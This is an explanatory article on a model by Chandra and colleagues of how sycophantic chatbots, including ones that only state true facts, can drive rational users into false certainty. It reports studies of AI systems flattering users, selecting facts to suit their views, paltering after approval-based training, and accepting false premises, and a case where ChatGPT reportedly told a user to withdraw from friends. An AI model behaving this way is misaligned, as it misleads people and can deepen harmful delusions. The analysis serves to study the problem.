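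This reversal arises mostly because the definition of a catastrophic spiral counts a single moment of false certainty. The random bot's users move in and out of false certainty because its replies don't depend on what they believe, while the sycophant's users stay there because each opinion they voice brings another reply supporting it. The sycophant would rank as more harmful if the measure were how many users were still deluded at the end of a very long conversation.

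Both bots invent facts, so comparing them doesn't show whether a sycophantic bot can cause a spiral without stating falsehoods. Such a bot could also favor the user's opinion by choosing which true facts to mention.

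## Why is a chatbot that tells only the truth not enough?

To test whether choosing among true facts is enough to cause a spiral, Chandra and colleagues simulated the factual sycophant. When it replies sycophantically, it reports whichever of the day's true facts best supports the view the user has just voiced:

sycophantic reply = the (i, Dᵢ) that maximizes p(H = H* | reply)

The truthful chatbot follows the same rule as the hallucinating sycophant, except that it can't change a fact's real value, Dᵢ. If none of the day's facts supports the user's view, the bot has to report one that counts against that view.

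The factual sycophant represents a chatbot that uses retrieval-augmented generation but was still trained to win users' approval. With this technique, software searches the web or a document collection for relevant passages, and the language model writes its answer from them, usually with citations. Developers use it to reduce hallucination. It can keep a chatbot faithful to its sources, but the chatbot may still favor some sources over others.

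*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses the similar term "factual sycophancy" to mean nearly the opposite, that a model endorses a claim it would otherwise recognize as false.

### Why the truth might be expected to win

In the simulations, three in five facts favor the truth, so about 120 of the 200 facts the bot draws over 100 rounds do. The bot can report only facts it has drawn. The user also voices her opinions at random, so even someone who leans towards the false claim sometimes expresses the true view and gets support for it. Chandra and colleagues thought this randomness might outweigh the bot's influence.

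The naive user had fewer catastrophic spirals overall with the factual sycophant than with either of the bots that invent facts. But her rate of spiraling still rose with the sycophancy rate π, and it was already significantly above the impartial baseline at π = 0.1. The researchers concluded that forcing a chatbot to be truthful helps but does not fully solve the problem.

### How true reports build a false belief

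A calculation from the paper's settings shows how this happens. With two facts to choose from, a sycophantic reply depends on the day's draw as follows:

| The day's two facts | Chance | Report if the user voices the truth | Report if she voices the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both favor the truth | 36% | For the truth | For the truth |
| One favors each side | 48% | For the truth | For the false claim |
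| Both favor the false claim | 16% | For the false claim | For the false claim |

The bot can choose which claim to support only when the facts conflict, which happens in just under half of all rounds. If the user states the false claim, the bot can report a true fact that supports it 64% of the time, whereas an impartial bot would do so 40% of the time. If she states the truth, she hears support for it 84% of the time instead of 60%.

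Let p again be her belief in the truth. Combining the sycophantic and impartial replies gives:

chance that a report favors the truth = 0.6 + 0.48π(p − 0.5)

At a belief of 50%, the second term is zero, so the reply has a 60% chance of favoring the truth whatever the value of π. An undecided user therefore gets the same mix of reports from the factual sycophant as from an impartial bot. The hallucinating sycophant misleads her from the first round, when its reply has only a 52% chance of favoring the truth at π = 0.8. The factual sycophant does harm only after a few unlucky reports have moved her below 50%, and it speeds up her learning if she moves above 50%.

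The harm also grows more slowly. At π = 0.8, the tipping point comes when the user's belief in the truth falls to 24%. To get there, she has to hear three more reports supporting the false claim than supporting the truth. With the hallucinating sycophant, one unfavorable report is enough.

A false belief can sustain itself when the tipping point is above zero. For the factual sycophant, this happens only if π is greater than 5/12 (about 42%). The threshold for the hallucinating sycophant is 1/6 (about 17%). Both are below the paper's rough estimate of π for real chatbots, which is 50% to 70%.

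As with the hallucinating sycophant, more users spiral than with an impartial bot, even below the threshold. If conversations had no time limit, about 1.3% of naive users would at some point become 99% sure of the false claim at π = 0.1, compared with 0.8% for the impartial bot. At π = 1, 15% would, compared with 50% for the hallucinating sycophant.

The user mistakenly treats a selected fact as if the bot had picked it at random. Suppose that every reply is sycophantic and she has just voiced the false claim. The bot has an 84% chance of reporting a fact that supports her if the claim is true and a 64% chance if it is false, so the likelihood ratio in favor of the claim is 0.84 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.3. The bot reports a fact that contradicts her only when both facts do so, which makes that report much stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio against the claim of 0.36 ÷ 0.16, or 2.25. The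 naive user counts both as 1.5, so even though every report she hears is true, she gives too much weight to agreement and too little to contradiction.

### The effect of having more facts

The convenient choice of k = 2 facts per round makes truthfulness look more protective than it would be if the bot had many facts at hand. The bot lacks a true fact in support of the false claim only when all k facts favor the truth, which has a probability of 0.6ᵏ. For a user who is certain of the false claim, the threshold for a self-sustaining belief works out as:

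π = 0.1 ÷ (0.6 − 0.6ᵏ)

| Facts to choose from (k) | Chance that none supports the false claim | Sycophancy rate above which a false belief sustains itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | None |
| 2 | 36% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 19.1% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 16.8% |

A bot with only one fact has nothing to select and behaves exactly like an impartial bot. With ten facts, it almost always has a true one that suits the user, and its threshold is nearly the same as the hallucinating sycophant's 16.7%. The protection at a belief of 50% also disappears, since at k = 10 and π = 1 the first report favors the truth only 50.3% of the time.

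The figures below show how much difference this makes. They are the calculated chances that a naive user ever reaches 99% confidence in the false claim in a conversation with no time limit, so some are higher than the rates for 100 rounds.

| Sycophancy rate (π) | Hallucinating sycophant | Factual sycophant, 2 facts | Factual sycophant, 10 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 1.3% | 3.2% |
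| 0.2 | 9.3% | 2.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6.4% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 12% | 43% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% | 49% |

At π = 0.5, banning false statements cuts the risk of spiraling by about four fifths if the bot has two facts to choose from (k = 2), but hardly at all if it has ten (k = 10). The paper's finding that a truthful sycophant can still cause spirals holds for any k above one.

A chatbot that can search the web can usually find far more than two facts. *DeepTRACE*, an August 2025 audit by Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, examined five "deep research" tools, which search the web repeatedly and write long reports. The tools' averages ranged from 4 to 57 listed sources per answer. But those answers also contained many statements, while the simulated bot reports only one fact per round. The danger comes from the facts a chatbot could mention but leaves out, so a chatbot that found ten facts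 and reported all ten would leave no room for selection.

Truthfulness protects the user better when the evidence is clear, because few true facts then support the false claim. If nine facts in ten favored the truth, a factual sycophant with two facts to choose from could not sustain a false belief at any value of π. With ten to choose from, it could do so only if π were above about 73%, compared with 44% for a hallucinating sycophant.

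### Do real chatbots select facts in this way?

A real chatbot would behave like the factual sycophant if it chose which true statements to make based on the user's opinion. Researchers have tested parts of this behavior, mostly in single exchanges.

Training a chatbot on human approval can make it mislead people with true statements. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. The study compared small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback in 1,200 simulated shopping scenarios, where the assistant could see product details that the customer could not. After the training, paltering rose by 57.8% and its estimated harm to the customer nearly doubled, making it the most harmful of the four kinds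 of misleading language measured. Unsupported claims rose almost as much, so the trained models did not mislead only with true statements. The customers also asked about products and did not argue for a belief, so the results are evidence about training on approval in general, not about agreement with a user's opinion.

Xiao and Yu (2026) ran the closest test of selection in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. They gave each model a tool for searching small collections of documents about fictional people and events, with balanced sets supporting a right and a wrong answer. Each model answered the same question with and without a remark from the user. In the remark, the user suggested the wrong answer, admitted to being unsure and asked the model to check.

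In 200 paired trials per model, the remark reduced how often two OpenAI models found any document that contradicted the user, by 55.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 41 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The accuracy of both fell by more than 40 points. Qwen3-Next usually still found these documents but opened them less often. Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 mostly opened them but gave fewer correct answers with the remark than without it. The remark had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, so a chatbot with a search tool doesn't have to follow the user's guess.

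The results for the two OpenAI models resemble the factual sycophant's selection of facts, but they may have a simpler cause. The search tool ranked documents by matching words, so a model that included the user's suggested name in its query would get more documents containing that name, even if it had no tendency to please. The effect on the user could be similar, because she would still see a biased sample of the evidence. However, the models also endorsed wrong answers, which the factual sycophant never does.

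AI tools also give one-sided answers to debate questions. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 168 questions on contested subjects to AI search and research tools, many with a position built into the wording, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels. They counted an answer as one-sided unless it included points both for and against that position. Between 55% and 95% of the deep research tools' answers were one-sided. GPT-5's tool gave one-sided answers to both the "pro" and the "con" wording of the same debate.

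GPT-5's tool is also the closest of the five to a factual sycophant. Only 12.5% of its relevant statements lacked support in its own sources, compared with 54% to 98% for the other four, yet more than half of its answers to debate questions were one-sided. Part of this one-sidedness may come from answering the question as asked, since a user who asks why something cannot work is asking for reasons against it. A naive user would still be misled if she took the answer as a fair sample of the evidence.

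Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about health questions in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*. They argue that an answer drawn accurately from its sources can still mislead patients by taking facts out of context or leaving out important sources, and that this can reinforce patients' existing misconceptions.

Wording matters much less when the chatbot can't choose which documents to use. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same summaries of clinical trials and asked about each treatment in positive and negative terms, such as how effective or how ineffective it was. The positive and negative versions led to the same conclusion about the trials' findings 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% when the same positive question was asked twice, so the change of wording accounted for only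 about four percentage points of disagreement. The inconsistency grew in longer conversations where a simulated patient kept pressing one view, which are closer to the setting of a delusional spiral.

Chatbots do much worse when a question contains a false premise. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked four chatbots with live web search about recent news, then changed a detail in each question so that it assumed something untrue. The chatbots answered 88% to 96% of the ordinary questions correctly, but only 19% to 70% of the altered ones. Gemini 3 Pro accepted the false premise 20% of the time and GPT-5 64%. The researchers call this sycophancy at the retrieval level, because the chatbots took the user's version of events as given and looked for information to fit it.

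A chatbot that builds on a user's false premise ends up asserting something untrue, as the hallucinating sycophant does, even if it cites real articles. This is different from choosing which truths to tell. The test therefore shows that retrieval doesn't guarantee truthfulness, but gives little evidence about what would happen if it did. The altered questions were also designed to mislead the chatbots, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary use.

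At least one large product, Google's AI Overviews, showed no clear sign of following the user's framing. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) searched Google for 118 questions about pregnancy and baby care, each in a positive, a neutral and a negative version. For example, they asked whether juice is safe or unsafe for infants. They found no statistically significant link between the tone of the question and the tone of the summary (p = 0.08). Earlier studies had reported such a link but had not held the topic and type of question constant.

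A p-value of 0.08 doesn't rule out a modest effect. The researchers suggest that Google may have corrected for the wording of questions, or that medical consensus on these subjects leaves less room for different answers. The second explanation would fit the model, in which a truthful bot can do little to support a false belief when nearly all the facts contradict it.

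## Why does a warned user remain vulnerable in the model, and by how much?

Chandra and colleagues tested whether a warning would protect people by replacing the naive user with an informed one, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often it is. In the simulations, she still became 99% sure of the false claim slightly more often with a moderately sycophantic bot than with an impartial one. A user who understands how the bot works can become that sure of a false claim at most about 1% of the time, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considers possible.

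The informed user represents someone reached by an awareness campaign, such as news coverage, public service messages or mandatory warnings on AI products. The researchers wanted to know why Torres and Brooks kept spiraling after they began to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them. Wishful thinking could explain this, but sycophancy could also be hard to detect, even for a perfect reasoner.

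### Four levels of reasoning

The model builds up the informed user's reasoning in levels, each of which takes account of the one below:

- **Level 0:** The impartial bot doesn't reason about the user at all.
- **Level 1:** The naive user reads every reply as if a level 0 bot had sent it.
- **Level 2:** The sycophantic bot chooses its replies to validate a level 1 user.
- **Level 3:** The informed user reads every reply as the work of a level 2 bot whose sycophancy rate, π, she doesn't know.

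Economists call this kind of structure a cognitive hierarchy. Linguists use a similar one to explain how listeners work out what speakers mean by considering why they chose their words. The model's hierarchy stops at level 3, so the bot doesn't change its behavior when the user becomes suspicious.

At the start, the informed user gives equal weight to every value of π from 0 to 1, so her average estimate is 50%. After each reply she updates her belief about H and π together:

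new belief in (H, π) ∝ p(reply | H, π, her voiced view) × old belief in (H, π)

The warned user compares each reply with the opinion she just voiced, which the naive user never does. Frequent agreement suggests that π is high, so she should give agreement less weight.

### What agreement is worth to a suspicious user

Suppose she is 50% sure that vaccines are safe and voices a doubt about them. Suppose also that the bot is a hallucinating sycophant and that she takes π to be 0.5. A sycophantic reply always agrees with her, while an impartial one agrees 60% of the time if vaccines are dangerous and 40% of the time if they are safe. So:

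chance of agreement if vaccines are dangerous = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8

chance of agreement if vaccines are safe = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

For the informed user, the likelihood ratio of agreement is 0.8 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.14, compared with 1.5 for the naive user. Agreement therefore raises the informed user's belief that vaccines are dangerous from 50% to 53%, while the naive user's rises to 60%.

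When the chatbot contradicts a warned user, the contradiction keeps its full weight as evidence, because only an impartial reply can contradict her. An impartial reply does so 40% of the time if she is right and 60% of the time if she is wrong. Since half the replies are impartial, the overall chance of a contradiction is 20% if she is right and 30% if she is wrong. The likelihood ratio against her view is therefore still 1.5, the same as if every reply were impartial.

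Taking π as 0.5 is exact for the first reply, because the user's average estimate of π is 50% and the chance of agreement rises linearly with π. After that reply, her estimate rises to 56% if the chatbot agreed and falls to 33% if it disagreed.

Each further agreement with the same view is worth less than the last. By calculation, the second has a likelihood ratio of 1.10 and the third 1.07. After n agreements and no disagreements, her odds on the view are:

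odds = 1.5 × (1 − 0.6ⁿ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − 0.4ⁿ⁺¹)

This never exceeds 1.5, however large n becomes, so repeated agreement can raise her belief from 50% to at most 60%, the same increase a single report from a trusted source would produce. The same limit applies if she changes her mind and the bot agrees with everything she says. A naive user, by contrast, would be 99.2% sure after twelve agreements in a row.

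So the informed user can become 99% sure of the false claim only if the bot sometimes contradicts her, because contradiction makes it look honest. The next agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.22 after one contradiction and 1.27 after two.

In an unlucky conversation, the user might start by voicing the true view, and the bot might contradict her several times with real but misleading facts. She infers that the bot is mostly impartial and starts to lean towards the false claim. When the bot then agrees with her, she gives its agreement too much weight.

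The timing of the warning also matters. Suppose a naive user learns about sycophancy only after hearing twelve agreements and no contradictions. If she reinterprets the whole conversation as the informed user would, her belief falls from 99.2% to 60%. If she is only suspicious of later replies, she remains 99.2% sure until something contradicts her. Torres and Brooks grew suspicious partway through, but the informed user is warned before the first message, so her results do little to explain why the two men carried on.

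### What happened in the simulations

On average, informed users learned how sycophantic their bot was. Those talking to a highly sycophantic bot ended with high estimates of π and stayed close to 50% on H, because they had found no reliable source of information. Those talking to a less sycophantic bot took its reports more seriously and became increasingly confident of the truth.

The averages don't show that a small number of users spiraled catastrophically. The table gives the rate of catastrophic spirals for each combination of user type and sycophant type.

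| User and bot | Where the rate is significantly above the impartial baseline | What happens as π rises | Top of the chart's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, hallucinating | π = 0.1 and above | Rises to 50% | 60% |
| Naive, factual | π = 0.1 and above | Rises | 60% |
| Informed, hallucinating | π = 0.1 to 0.5 | Rises, then falls from about 0.6 | 1.5% |
| Informed, factual | π = 0.2 and above | Rises | 1.5% |

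Informed users spiraled far less often than naive users at every level of sycophancy. The difference in scale is easy to miss because the researchers drew the charts at the same size.

With the hallucinating sycophant, an informed user's risk of a catastrophic spiral was highest at moderate values of π. Chandra and colleagues attribute the decline at higher values to the user quickly noticing such frequent flattery and growing skeptical. At π = 1, the hallucinating sycophant never contradicts her, so the 60% ceiling applies and her risk is zero.

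The rate was significantly above the baseline even at π = 0.5, where the bot's true sycophancy rate equals the user's initial average estimate. Starting with the right average doesn't protect her completely, because she is still unsure of π and a run of misleading replies can move her estimate away from the truth.

The researchers also paired the informed user with the bot that invents facts at random. As with naive users, this bot generally caused significantly fewer spirals than the sycophant. The exception was at π = 0.8 and above, where the sycophant is easy to spot because its replies so often match the user's opinions, a pattern that random inventions lack.

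When the bot is honest, a warned user learns from it more slowly than a naive user would, because she discounts its agreement at first. When the bot is very sycophantic, the warning leaves her uncertain instead of deluded, but no better informed about vaccines than when she started.

### Why a truthful sycophant misleads warned users more often

Combining the two remedies worked less well than informing users alone. Informed users were more likely to spiral with a factual sycophant than with either of the bots that invent facts, even though the factual sycophant was the least harmful of the three for naive users. Informed users still spiraled much less often than naive users when both talked to a factual sycophant.

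Chandra and colleagues suggest that selected truths leave weaker statistical evidence than inventions do. This holds in the paper's settings. As π rises from 0 to 1, the chance that the bot agrees with a user who voices the false claim increases from 40% to 100% for the hallucinating sycophant, but only to 64% for the factual one.

The user also learns less about π from each reply by the factual sycophant than from one by the hallucinating sycophant. A first contradiction lowers her estimate from 50% to 45% with the factual sycophant and to 33% with the hallucinating one.

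Even a warned user who could detect sycophancy perfectly would remain vulnerable, because agreement from a truthful bot is real evidence. The bot can agree only when it has a true fact that supports her view. If π is 0.5, the bot agrees with probability 0.72 when her view is right and 0.52 when it is wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 1.38. The table gives the correct ratio for a user who knows π exactly.

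| Sycophancy rate (π) | Agreement from a hallucinating sycophant | Agreement from a factual sycophant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.27 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 1.38 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.31 |

At π = 1, the user should ignore a hallucinating sycophant's agreement because it is worthless as evidence, but she is right to keep updating on a factual sycophant's agreement, which still has most of its evidential value. By calculation, 16 agreements in a row from the factual sycophant would make an informed user 99% sure of her view even though she starts out unsure of π, while no number of agreements from the hallucinating sycophant could do this.

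The factual sycophant leads more warned users to false certainty than the hallucinating one does, partly because it gives them enough information to become certain at all. The same replies also help many more of them reach the truth, so the result is a poor argument for tolerating hallucinations. At high values of π, a hallucinating sycophant is harmless to a warned user only because she has learned to disregard it.

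### The 1-in-99 limit

Bayes' rule limits how often this can happen. The limit described earlier on misleading evidence from an honest source also applies to a dishonest one, provided the user's model of that source is correct.

Consider every conversation that ends at the moment the user first becomes 99% sure of the false claim, H = 0. She began with even odds, and her odds on H = 0 are now at least 99 to 1. By Bayes' rule, each of these conversations must be at least 99 times as probable if H = 0 as if H = 1. Adding them all up gives:

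chance of reaching 99% if H = 0 ≥ 99 × chance of reaching 99% if H = 1

The left-hand side is a probability, so it can't be more than 1. Therefore:

chance of reaching 99% if H = 1 ≤ 1/99 ≈ 1.01%

In the simulations H = 1 is true, so this is the largest possible chance of a catastrophic spiral. The user's own messages don't affect the argument, because she draws each one from her current belief, which depends only on the conversation so far. The chance of that message is therefore the same whether H is 0 or 1.

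Fowlie (2021), in *Derivation of Kerridge's law*, derives the general form of the limit:

chance that belief in the truth ever falls to p ≤ p ÷ (1 − p) × prior odds on the false claim

With p = 1% and even prior odds, the limit is again 1/99. As with an honest source, it holds however long the conversation lasts.

The limit applies to the rate averaged over the user's prior on π. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) gives a short proof of the same bound and shows that it generally holds only on average when a hypothesis contains an unknown quantity such as π. The rate at one value of π can exceed 1.01% if the rates at other values are low enough to keep the average within the limit. The hump in the hallucinating sycophant's results is consistent with this.

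If a user knew π exactly, the guarantee would hold for her at that value. Her calculated risk with a hallucinating sycophant, in a conversation with no time limit, would be between 0.67% and 1.01% at every value of π below 1. A user who trusts an impartial bot has a risk of 0.77%, so sycophancy would add at most about a quarter of a percentage point. Any true rate above 1.01% in the simulations must therefore come from uncertainty about π.

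The naive user lacks this protection because her model of the bot is wrong. Averaged over all values of π, roughly a quarter of naive users spiral when talking to the hallucinating sycophant. The warning reduces this to 1% or less.

Warned users thus remain vulnerable only in the sense that their risk can be measurably higher than with an impartial bot. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the increase is small in some cases, but argue that it matters when a billion people use chatbots. In the model, a warning is still very effective for anyone who understands it fully and applies it from the start.

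The limit is so low partly because 99% is such a demanding threshold. For a user who starts at 50%, it loosens quickly at lower levels of confidence:

| Confidence in the false claim | Largest possible chance of ever reaching it |
|---|---|
| 75% | 33% |
| 90% | 11% |
| 95% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 1.0% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% |

These are upper bounds, and the actual rates may be well below them. But they are high enough that a warned user could become fairly confident of something false much more often than the catastrophic rate suggests. The 1% figure is therefore not reassuring about a user who would cancel a vaccination appointment at 75% confidence.

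The limit also depends on the user's starting belief. Someone who is already 80% sure of the false claim has prior odds of 4 to 1, so her limit at the 99% threshold is 4/99, or about 4%. Someone who is already 99% sure when the warning arrives gets no protection from it.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user's position to Bayesian persuasion, a well-known result in economics. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that a persuader can influence even a perfectly rational listener who knows exactly what the persuader is doing.

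Their main example is a prosecutor who wants to convict every defendant. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including which tests to run and which witnesses to call, and must by law report the outcome in full.

With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty but also incriminates 3 out of every 7 innocent defendants:

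share of defendants incriminated = 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60%

chance that an incriminated defendant is guilty = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 50%

An incriminating result makes guilt exactly as likely as innocence, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to secure convictions.

She isn't making a mistake. Her belief in guilt is 50% for six defendants in ten and zero for the other four, which averages out to the original 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that Bayes' rule requires only that this average stay where it started, so the persuader can choose how to spread the individual beliefs around it.

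The main similarity between the judge and the chatbot user is that both can be misled even if they know how the source selects its evidence. The largest share of innocent defendants that any investigation could lead the judge to convict is the prior odds of guilt divided by the odds she requires to convict, which is (0.3 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 1, or 3/7. The same formula gives a corresponding figure of 1 ÷ 99 for the chatbot user.

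The difference in size therefore comes mostly from the different thresholds. The prosecutor misleads the judge in 43% of cases where the defendant is innocent because she will convict on a 50% chance of guilt. If she required 99%, the prosecutor could get only about 0.4% of innocent defendants convicted. Persuasion can't be nearly as powerful against a warned user at the paper's threshold as the example suggests.

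The comparison fails because the prosecutor and the sycophant have different aims. The prosecutor wants a conviction regardless of the truth, and chooses the investigation most likely to produce one. The sycophant's rule doesn't favor any particular answer about vaccines and isn't designed to bring anyone to 99% confidence.

A chatbot with a fixed aim is a closer match. *Sweet Little Lies* (2026) models an emotional support chatbot that benefits whenever a user engages with it, whatever his emotional state. The user engages only if he thinks he is likely enough to be in a bad state. The chatbot tells every user who is in a bad state that he is, and it can tell some users who are fine the same thing, as long as the message remains believable. With the prosecutor's numbers, it could mislead up to 3/7 of the users who are fine.

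The judge also knows the investigation's exact error rates, whereas the informed user has to estimate π as she goes along. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* describes a situation more like hers. A central bank publishes either its official report or a message chosen by the country's leader, and a firm deciding how much to invest can't tell which it has received. But the leader still chooses the message strategically.

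Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the persuader can't distort or conceal a result once it is known. The sycophant can do both, since it looks at the day's facts and then picks or invents one. This difference matters less than it appears to, because the sycophant follows a fixed rule and the informed user knows everything about that rule except the value of π. For her, the sycophant works like an investigation whose error rates she has to estimate.

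A company could have a persuader's aim even if its chatbot doesn't. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that gains nothing from agreement itself but wants its chatbot to look as reliable on the user's topic as it is on the tasks the company advertises. The company fixes a reporting policy in training. The user knows that policy, as the judge knows the prosecutor's, but she doesn't know whether the chatbot is as reliable on her topic as the company says.

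If users check every answer equally often, the company's best policy is to exaggerate, moving answers further from what the user expected. A more reliable chatbot would rely less on prior expectations, so users take surprising answers as a sign of quality. But if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, every optimal policy moves at least some answers closer to what the user already believes. Users check these answers less often, so they have fewer chances to discover the chatbot's weakness. Cheng and Reshidi thus show how a company could use sycophancy strategically even when users know about it, although the company's goal is to protect its reputation, not to convince anyone of a particular claim.

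## Is it a proof, and how much depends on the assumptions?

Chandra and colleagues showed, by simulating delusional spirals, that false certainty can arise without errors of reasoning. This is an existence result that holds in their model at the settings they ran. It isn't a mathematical proof, despite The Decoder's headline, *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*.

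For the naive user, the main claim is easy to prove without any simulation. With a hallucinating sycophant at π = 1, swapping the labels "true" and "false" would change nothing in the conversation, so she is exactly as likely to become certain of the false claim as of the true one. In a long conversation she almost always becomes certain of one of them, so her risk of ending up certain of the false claim is close to 50%. With an impartial bot, that risk is at most 0.8%. The running count gives the rates in between.

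The results for the informed user depend more on simulation. Bayes' rule caps her average risk at 1 in 99, but the evidence that it rises slightly above the impartial baseline comes from the researchers' simulations. *The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) rebuilt the model separately and got a spiral rate of 44.5% for naive users at π = 0.8, which agrees with the 44% calculated from the settings. The simulations are sound, so any doubts are about the assumptions.

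Most published criticism has come from people building further models. Ghosh and colleagues complain that earlier work, including this paper, uses "heuristic arguments and case studies" to explain how users move into a delusion. The criticism fits the paper's text, which describes the feedback in words and doesn't derive a tipping point.

### Earlier work on rational polarization

Chandra and colleagues place their model in a long line of research on how sensible reasoning can produce beliefs that look irrational. In the 2014 analysis by Jern, Chang and Kemp, two people draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence because they hold different background beliefs about what could have produced it.

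Kevin Dorst's *Rational Polarization* (2023) deals with a harder case, in which people can predict which way their own opinions will move. An ordinary Bayesian can't do this, because if she expected to become more confident, she would already have raised her estimate. Dorst proved that this is possible when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the rational response to it is unclear. Each step can be expected to make a person more accurate, even though the whole series predictably moves people's opinions further apart.

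Two naive chatbot users with the same background beliefs and unambiguous evidence can still reach opposite conclusions, because their early remarks change what the chatbot tells them next. This feedback is the paper's main addition to the tradition. But the result also depends on the users having a false belief about the chatbot. Dorst's reasoners need no such belief about their source, so the naive user's case is weaker evidence that rational people can be led to false beliefs.

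### Is the naive user really ideal?

The obvious objection to the title is that an ideal reasoner wouldn't be certain that a chatbot is impartial when it isn't. Statisticians follow a maxim called Cromwell's rule, which says not to give zero probability to something that could be true, because no evidence can then change your mind. The naive user breaks this rule by starting the conversation certain that the chatbot is impartial.

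A small departure from complete trust makes a large difference. Suppose she gives probability w to the bot's actual sycophancy rate and the rest to its being impartial. The 1-in-99 limit applies to her average risk over both possibilities, and the true one makes up a share w of that average. So:

chance of a catastrophic spiral ≤ 1 ÷ (99w)

| Probability she gives to the bot's true sycophancy rate | Largest possible chance of a catastrophic spiral |
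|---|---|
| 0% (naive user) | No limit |
| 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 4% |
| 50% | 2% |

At π = 0.8, a one-in-ten suspicion of the chatbot cuts the risk of spiraling from 44% to 10% or less. The high spiral rates in the paper occur only when the user trusts the chatbot almost completely.

Chandra and colleagues answer the objection with the informed user, whose model of the bot is correct except that she doesn't know π. She can still spiral, so the word "ideal" in the title is defensible. But her average risk is at most about 1%. The rates of 30% to 50% are for a different user, who is doubtfully ideal, so quoting the title alongside the 50% figure combines results for two different users.

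Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sketch a model in which users know what level of sycophancy to expect. These users decode the advice, as a reader might discount a reference letter that is bound to be warm, so the amount of sycophancy doesn't affect how far apart people with opposite leanings end up. It matters only if the chatbot flatters more than users expect, or if they are naive about it. Decoding works only if the message contains some information. A hallucinating sycophant at π = 1 provides none, so a warned user can do no better than ignore it.

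### The 50% starting belief

The most important assumption may be that the user starts out undecided. Few people would give even odds that they live in a simulated universe. Chandra and colleagues write that a higher starting belief in the truth lowers the overall rates but doesn't change the relative patterns between conditions.

That holds only for modest changes. The table gives the calculated chance that a naive user talking to the hallucinating sycophant ever becomes 99% sure of the false claim in a conversation with no time limit.

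| Starting belief in the false claim | π = 0 | π = 0.1 | π = 0.5 | π = 0.8 | π = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 3.3% | 31% | 44% | 50% |
| 31% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 8.5% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 16% | 0.15% | 0.46% | 1.3% | 0.79% | 0.48% |
| 8% | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.14% | 0.03% | 0.005% |

If a user starts out 8% confident in the false claim, a very sycophantic bot is safer for her than an impartial one, because she usually voices the sensible view and the bot agrees with it. An impartial bot would occasionally give her an unlucky run of facts against that view.

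The model doesn't explain how a person comes to believe something she first thought absurd. In the reported cases, the chatbot may have helped to raise the idea, or the user may have moved towards it through steps that each seemed plausible, as Brooks did when he went from a question about pi to a new theory of mathematics. Neither can happen in the simulation, because the bot only supports one of two fixed answers.

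The danger is much greater for a user who already suspects that the false claim is true. A user who starts out 69% sure of it has a 64% chance of a catastrophic spiral at π = 0.5, compared with 1.7% if the bot is impartial.

### A single yes-or-no question

Real beliefs come in networks, so reducing them to one question could bias the results either way. An elaborate delusion should be harder to reach than a single false answer, because the user would have to accept many claims. But a heavy user discusses many subjects and could go wrong on any of them. If she had separate conversations about 20 unrelated questions with a bot at π = 0.1, a 3% risk on each would give her a 46% chance of becoming certain of at least one falsehood.

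### No evidence from outside the chat

The simulated user never reads a newspaper or talks to a friend. This raises the rate of spiraling, and the size of the effect is easy to calculate if the outside evidence is honest and as strong as one of the bot's facts. To the naive user, such a report is equivalent to an impartial reply, so outside reports dilute the bot's sycophancy. To bring the hallucinating sycophant down to the one-in-six threshold, below which a false belief can't sustain itself, she needs:

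outside reports per chatbot reply = 6π − 1

At π = 0.5 this is two outside reports for every reply, and at π = 0.7 it is 3.2. A person who occasionally asks a chatbot a question gets far more than that from ordinary life. Someone who exchanges hundreds of messages a day with it probably doesn't, especially after withdrawing from friends, as ChatGPT reportedly advised Torres to do.

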